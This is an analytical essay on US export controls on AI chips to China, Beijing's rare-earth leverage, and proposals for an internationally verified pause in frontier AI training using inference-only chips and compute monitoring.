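A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its code and data over the internet. Before November, American rules required licenses for shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips without a license and rent them to ByteDance.

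ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. Their share of the compute suitable for frontier training is higher, at a third, because they sit in larger clusters than most domestic chips. That third equals roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as much compute as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, so all of China's frontier-suitable compute is about three times what Anthropic had then. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

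On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule that requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. At the speed assumed earlier for the Sanders-Casar threshold, 760 chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so any frontier training run would exceed the limit. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

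Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and foreign companies could lose access to American technology, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). To impose these penalties, officials first have to learn who is using the chips. A data center can rent them to a company that rents them to another company, and the last one in the chain may be Chinese.

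The rule also leaves gaps. It does not cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify this. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok, but the same chips could train a frontier model at night. ChinaTalk calculates that for every tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would therefore add five or six months to the delay.

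Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has since built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but that industry insiders consider these far from enough. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled them.

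Judging by prices, the controls seem to make chips scarce in China without cutting off the supply. By the end of October, an unofficial seller there was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan.

American officials have not always wanted to enforce the rules. US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly against suspected Chinese fronts such as Megaspeed. When the department announced the November rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release (BIS, 2026).

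Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during a board investigation tied to reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump intervened, while congressional committees were still investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump takes credit for Huang's return, so he may not press Nvidia very hard.

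### How much the controls have slowed China

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Epoch AI also sorted clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents did not count toward China's share.

China's factories cannot yet replace the chips that export controls block. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. Many of these chips went into a huge data center in Inner Mongolia that has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. According to Hindustan Times, China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. That may be too pessimistic, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a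 prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. DeepSeek is also training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, and success would show that China can train a frontier model without Nvidia chips.

The shortage is already affecting Chinese companies. In November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it needed the chips for training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

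Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only about seven to nine months on most of the estimates given earlier. This gap doesn't show whether the controls work, though both critics and supporters can cite it as proof, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. China might have caught up by now, or it might still be seven months behind because its AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic and could not have bought nearly as many chips anyway.

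Distillation also hides some of the export controls' effect, because it lets a company with few chips reach a similar score with much less compute. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help implies that following American work cuts the lag roughly in half. The latest rule's effect may also take time to appear, because a model released today may depend on chips that its developer bought before that rule.

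Benchmarks also compare single models and don't measure how many copies a country can run. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one can run a million copies for research and the other only 100,000. Their benchmark scores would be the same, but the first country could automate far more AI research. If recursive self-improvement becomes the main source of progress, China's shortage of chips could matter much more than its current lag suggests.

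### China's hold on rare earths

Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China controls 91% of the world's rare-earth refining and 94% of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Mines in other countries do little to reduce dependence on China if their ore has to go there for refining.

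In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons makers use all three. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says many observers saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's chip controls. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licenses for seven rare earths, and in October it added five more. It also claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does over foreign chips made with American tools.

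The threat worked. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the October measures for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Trump approved the H200 sales soon afterward, although Nvidia had also lobbied for them.

The suspension now runs only until January 10, 2027, and the one on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27. China still prohibits exports of those three minerals to the American military. It also still requires licenses for the seven elements it restricted in April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

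Washington issued its November rule on rented chips despite this pressure. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the gallium suspension anyway. Both suspensions expire before the mid-February deadline for existing data centers to have their licenses, so Beijing can still bargain over how strictly Washington applies the rule.

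Trump said in November that American rare-earth production would catch up with China's within ten months. That seems very optimistic given China's share of refining. Still, each Chinese threat gives other countries a reason to build refineries, just as American chip controls give China a reason to build chip factories. Beijing has used its minerals mainly to press the United States to loosen its controls, and it can't use them to directly control how fast American companies train their models.

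### Slowing only the other side

Export controls pass several of the tests that other institutions fail. The US government has clear authority over Nvidia and considerable influence over foreign suppliers, and it can impose penalties that companies fear. But it uses these powers only against its rivals, so export controls don't limit how many chips OpenAI can buy from Nvidia.

The rules may even speed up American training. When demand exceeds what TSMC can make, a chip that does not go to Alibaba can go to Microsoft. The H200 terms explicitly protect American customers' supply. In November a congressional advisory commission recommended blocking any chip exports to China that would divert manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States. These rules mostly change who gets the chips, whereas a policy meant to slow AI worldwide would reduce the total number.

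Supporters of the controls argue that a bigger lead gives American companies time to work on safety. Amodei wants tighter controls for this reason. If the rule on rented chips eventually added three months to China's seven-month lag, then by the earlier calculation American companies could stop completely for ten months, instead of seven, before China caught up.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because no law requires anyone to spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic's six-week delay used up some of the lead. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and a company worried about its American competitors gains nothing from China being further behind. Controls would provide time for safety much more reliably if Congress combined them with domestic limits, as Amodei now proposes.

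Critics argue that the controls make the race more dangerous. The 2025 Cairo Review essay says they have blocked progress toward international safety rules, which cannot work without China. The essay also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were using TSMC's chips to approach AGI. It quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

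The controls do give Beijing a reason to believe that Washington wants to win rather than slow down, which makes cooperation less likely in a stag hunt. But the critics overstate how much cooperation the controls prevent. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in 2026 while the controls were in force, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced the rule on rented chips. Both governments also have other reasons to reject limits on training. Trump opposes such limits even for American companies, and China's economic plans depend on AI spreading quickly.

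Huang objects to the controls on commercial grounds, arguing that China should stay dependent on American chips instead of developing its own. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s weakens this argument, because China is trying to replace Nvidia even when Washington allows the sales. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could push Chinese companies to take domestic chips more seriously, but expects progress to take a while.

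Washington could also offer China more chips in return for an agreement to limit training in ways both sides can verify. The offer is worth most while Huawei remains far behind. So far the United States has relaxed its controls for trade concessions and has not asked for any limit on Chinese training. The same few suppliers could also support a joint halt in chip production, which would slow both countries, but Washington would have to accept the kind of shortage for American companies that it now imposes on Chinese ones.

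## A proposed treaty to pause AI training by changing the chips

The companies that supply the world's AI chips could also stop making chips that can train new models, for China or anyone else. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Under the proposal, the United States and China, ideally with other countries, would stop training frontier models for about ten years and gradually replace today's AI chips with ones that can only run existing models. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus.

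### From training chips to inference-only chips

Most of today's advanced AI chips can both train models and run finished ones. The hardwired pause would separate the two uses in four steps:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make *inference-only* chips instead, which run models that have passed safety standards but are useless in practice for training new ones.
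3. Owners register their old chips, let inspectors check that they are not training models, and retire them as the new chips arrive.
4. A few internationally governed "scientific preserves" keep chips that can train, for research that everyone can see.

*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Fithian, Holliday and the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen, claims that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

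The plan's main advantage is that a country could not resume training the day it left. After the phase-out, its data centers would hold chips that cannot train AI, so it would first have to manufacture new ones. *AI Breakout Time* compares this kind of design to the Iran nuclear agreement, which also lengthened the time cheating would take, and blames that agreement's collapse largely on politics rather than its design. Politics could also end a pause built into the chips, but a country that left would have to wait much longer to benefit.

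Other plans for a pause let the stock of training chips keep growing. In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute grows during such a pause, a country that cheats needs less time each year to surpass the most capable models from before the pause. If each side's chips doubled annually, a training run using the same share of a country's chips would take 145 days at the start but 18 days three years later, leaving the other side far less time to notice and respond. A hardwired pause avoids this because only the number of inference-only chips grows.

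### What stops a chip from training

During inference, a chip reads a model's weights and combines them with the user's input to produce an answer. During training, the chip also has to work backward through the model, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and change the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, while inference needs two or fewer. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange their corrections quickly.

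Engineers could make training impractical by leaving out the operations for the backward step, limiting memory, or slowing the links between chips. They could also add a lock that accepts only models with an approved digital signature. The most drastic option is to etch a model's weights into the chip so that nobody can change them.

Taalas, a Toronto startup, already sells a chip that applies this idea on a small scale. The chip, called the HC1, contains a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. According to *Hardwired*, Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests. At eight billion parameters per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips.

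Etched chips are a poor investment today because a better model arrives every few months. Eichengreen and his colleagues argue that a pause would make them more attractive, since the approved model would stay current for years. But developers could not retrain an etched model to fix a dangerous flaw. The HC1 allows some repairs because it can load small sets of additional weights, but someone has to train those on another chip.

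Less drastic designs are also less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that owners could probably repurpose some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Others may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a fixed order, but a government determined to cheat would work hard to get around that.

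Chips that train slowly may still be unsafe in large numbers. If an inference-only chip trains at 1% of the speed of a normal chip, ten million of them can do as much training as 100,000 normal chips. Other countries might notice if ten million chips stopped serving customers, but a treaty would be safer with chips that are thousands of times slower at training or that physically cannot change a model's weights.

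### How long cheating would remain visible

Fithian thinks anyone breaking the treaty would struggle to hide a frontier training run because it uses so many chips for so long. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed used in earlier examples, 100,000 chips would take about 145 days to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. This fits Fithian's estimate that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

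Cheating becomes easier as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the run will need 1/243 as many operations after five years. About 410 chips could then finish it in the same 145 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost around $12 million. They would need only about 0.6 megawatts of power, so a cheat could hide them in an ordinary office building.

*Is a pause enforceable* estimates that enforcement would break down for clusters smaller than roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, even if nobody actively concealed them. With concealment, larger clusters might also escape detection. The table shows that a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 145 days.

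| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after five years to match the original run | Years until 10,000 chips could match it | Years until 10,000 chips could achieve the equivalent of ten such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 33,000 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 3,100 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The last column is probably the fairest test of the plan. Someone who cheated by spending years secretly copying Astra would gain little if approved copies were already in use everywhere. Eichengreen and his colleagues are more concerned with models much more advanced than Astra, which they say would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years to train.

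Even by that test, a pause would be reliable for only about four years if training efficiency tripled every year. For a pause to stay reliable for ten years, efficiency would have to improve by less than about 1.6 times a year. Progress could slow that much, because companies would have less reason to pay for research on training and fewer large clusters to test new ideas on. But AI models could also search for better methods, and transparent work in the scientific preserves could teach cheats how to train with fewer chips. A government could restrict such research, though in the United States the First Amendment would make it hard to stop researchers from publishing.

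A cheat could also train more slowly, since 10,000 chips could complete the original run in just under four years without any improvement in methods. Anthropic is less confident than Fithian about detection. It wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reported. Fithian's argument is strong for the first few years of a pause, but Anthropic's becomes stronger as training requires fewer chips.

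### Finding the chips that already exist

A hardwired pause must account for almost every powerful chip already sold. Fithian told Nautilus that these chips leave long paper trails, because manufacturers record their sales and businesses that buy $10 million worth of computers report the purchase to save on taxes. David Krueger, a computer scientist in Montreal, co-wrote the paper with Fithian. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says the team's analysis suggests that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

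The remaining 0.1% could still matter. If the world has 20 million chips as powerful as the H100, 0.1% is 20,000, enough to complete the 5 × 10^26 run in about two years. If training efficiency tripled every year, then five years later the same chips could do the equivalent of 49 such runs in 145 days. Breakdowns would not solve the problem, since even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years. But anyone cheating would have to gather the missing chips in one place, and many would probably belong to unrelated owners or be in landfill.

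Chip smuggling shows that paper trails can mislead. *5G CATS* (2026) cites a report that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, or roughly 33,000 chips at $30,000 each. On October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that over $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In these cases, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. The middle estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone is 140,000, more than one frontier training run needs.

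Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. Beijing has little reason to help Washington find smuggled chips now, but it would have one if both governments wanted a pause to work. A census would also show how many chips were missing, even if it could not locate them. If Nvidia's records showed five million chips sold to a region and owners could account for only 4.9 million, inspectors would know to look for the other 100,000. But if Beijing itself were cheating, it could claim that the missing chips had broken.

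Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That would make it hard for China to take a large lead in secret, but it would still have more than enough hardware for a single forbidden run. By ChinaTalk's illustrative figures, China uses the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s suited to frontier training, 36 times what the example requires.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

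The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training directly, without changing chip designs.

| | Hardwired pause | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No new chips that can train frontier models | No training run above 10^24 operations |
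| Existing chips | Owners register and eventually retire them | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s goes into a monitored data center |
| New chips | Inference-only | Monitored data centers only |
| Research | Open work in scientific preserves | Restrictions on research that would make AI more capable or easier to train in secret |
| Length | About ten years | Until development is safe, potentially decades |

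MIRI's threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar bill and a 500th of the run in the example. The draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, which would stop companies from greatly improving today's models through reinforcement learning. The cluster limit fits the training limit well, since 16 chips at the assumed speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

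Better methods would weaken this threshold too. If they improved threefold each year, within six years a developer could match the 5 × 10^26 run with fewer than 10^24 operations. The draft's restrictions on research could slow that improvement. They make the draft more complete than a limit on chips alone, but also far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to judge what researchers may study.

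Members would track chip production, inspect registered data centers, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, adds monitoring devices that check whether chips are training forbidden models and whether anyone has tampered with them. Registered chips could still run existing AI systems.

The draft is also much more forceful toward violators. Members could start with trade restrictions and other economic pressure, then escalate to sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a project that threatened to create superintelligence. They could take these steps even against countries that had never joined. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that a treaty has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.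 But a threat to bomb data centers in China or the United States has the same credibility problem as the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and his colleagues.

The hardwired pause relies more on what each side would lose if the agreement collapsed. In Mint, Eichengreen and his colleagues say leaders should understand that they are playing a *repeated game*, in which cheating today means losing cooperation later. If the prisoner's dilemma from the first section is played every year, a side that cheats gains 1 a year until the other notices, then loses 1 a year because both sides race. If the other side notices after one year, the cheater ends up no better off as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If noticing takes two years, the cheater must value next year's payoff at least 71% as much.

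Better detection can therefore make a promise credible without outside punishment. The calculation fails if a secret project could win the race outright, because the winner would no longer need the other side's cooperation. Eichengreen and his colleagues acknowledge the temptation to cheat and worry that leaders may lack the necessary patience.

### Checking what a chip is doing

Until inference-only chips replace the old ones, inspectors would have to verify what registered chips are doing without seeing companies' secrets. They could soon begin using simple methods, such as counting serial numbers, sealing equipment, and installing cables that carry data too slowly for thousands of chips to train together. Most inference would still work, because a small group of chips can answer a question by itself.

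They could also ask a data center to keep a sealed record of each job it runs. They would then choose some jobs at random and run them again on a trusted computer. A record is false if the answers do not match. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. This method only catches false records. To catch a data center that leaves forbidden jobs out of its records, they would have to compare the records with its power use and total capacity.

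A third approach builds monitoring into the chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes both tracking chips and redesigning them to help governments control how people use them. *5G CATS* proposes that chips obtain cryptographic authorization over 5G mobile networks, which could reveal a diverted chip much sooner than shipping records do. But the millions of chips already sold would lack these features, and a government with a well-funded laboratory might remove them from new chips.

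*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, because an agreement may depend on whether countries can tell that others are complying. That caution is appropriate, since Fithian himself says the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Inspectors could now monitor registered chips in a large data center with simple equipment, but nobody has shown that they could do it for years in two rival countries while a government tried to fool them.

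### Progress without a large training run

Training and inference are no longer neatly separate, because modern training includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at a problem, which is inference, before the developer uses the best ones to adjust its weights. If inference accounts for 90% of the computing, a cheat could do that part on inference-only chips and would need only 10,000 hidden training chips instead of the 100,000 in the example.

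Whether this would work depends largely on the chip's design. A chip that only lacks the operations for training could still run each new version of the cheat's model, but a chip with a model's weights etched into it, or with a lock that accepts only approved models, could not. Holliday favors restricting chips in this way, and told Nautilus that it would prevent recursive self-improvement through new models, whether people or AI did the training. But a cheat could still have an approved model generate millions of solutions, then train a better model on them using hidden chips.

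Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer or by combining many attempts at an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) calculates that, with enough extra inference, an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24, which is the limit in MIRI's draft. The paper also finds that none of the existing rules based on training compute imposes any requirements on inference.

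A hardwired pause would lead to huge numbers of inference chips, so the world could run more copies of approved models for longer. This would bring many of the benefits people want from AI, but it would also help anyone using the models to plan cyberattacks or find more efficient training methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities may need to be able to restrict inference as well as training, for instance to stop uncontrolled automated AI research. *The Closing Window* adds that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. A pause would therefore be easier to enforce before such models exist.

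### The cost of a pause and what follows it

People could keep using existing AI during the pause, so they would lose much less than under a ban on AI. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% after Amodei's September essay. But analysts expected a pause in training to have little effect on AI companies' growth, because the companies could keep serving customers with current models. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis said there would not be "a material slowdown".

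That reassurance fits a short pause better than a ten-year one, because nobody knows what medicines or scientific discoveries a model from 2032 would have made possible. Eichengreen and his colleagues accept that their plan would slow AI and say that is its purpose. Some scientific work could continue in the preserves, but governments would have to decide which models count as science and which as attempts to advance the frontier. The developers of approved models could also become monopolists. Anthropic and OpenAI would face no new competitors for a decade, so governments might have to regulate their prices as they do for electricity companies.

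A pause can also add risk later. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress when the agreement ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some support for pausing early despite this danger. It models a lab that pauses for 12 months while compute keeps growing. In its scenario, an immediate pause prevents about seven times as much risk later as it adds while the lab waits. A pause that begins after about 13 months increases the total risk, because the lab's existing model is more dangerous by then. The result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster than that, a lab racing to catch up afterward could undo some of the benefit.

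The hardwired pause handles this danger better than most plans. When the pause ended, companies would own many inference-only chips but few that could train models, so progress would restart gradually as factories produced new training chips. Companies would still have ten years of new ideas to try at once, and governments might want to limit how quickly factories resumed making training chips.

### Who would order the factories to change

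A chip factory makes whatever design its customer supplies. TSMC makes both Taalas's chip and Nvidia's, and a production line that makes inference-only chips could make training chips again once it had the right design. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the factories. Eichengreen and his colleagues also say governments would have to monitor chip production strictly.

No single government could order every factory to switch. Export controls do not cover sales within the United States, so Congress would need to pass a new law to stop Nvidia from selling training chips there. Taiwan and South Korea would have to order their own chipmakers to switch, perhaps under American pressure, and only the Chinese government could give orders to SMIC and Huawei.

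Holliday says the paper studies only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing too. The two would then have good leverage over other countries, few of which could make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. If China refused, the suppliers could slow China down but probably not stop it. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might encourage China to join.

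He thinks political will may be the hardest part. Krueger is more hopeful. He argues that American voters showed they want a pause on AI itself in November, when they sided against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centers. Krueger also cites a poll in which 70% of Democrats supported American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. The ballot measures are weak evidence for his view, since people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bills. The poll is more relevant, but Trump could still veto any law.

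Waiting would make the pause harder to design and more dangerous. According to the United Nations, the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 16. Inference-only chips could take one to four years to develop, and factories would then need time to produce enough of them. Holliday thinks cyberattacks that crippled critical infrastructure could change policymakers' minds quickly. Governments would then have to begin the pause with existing chips and inspection methods.
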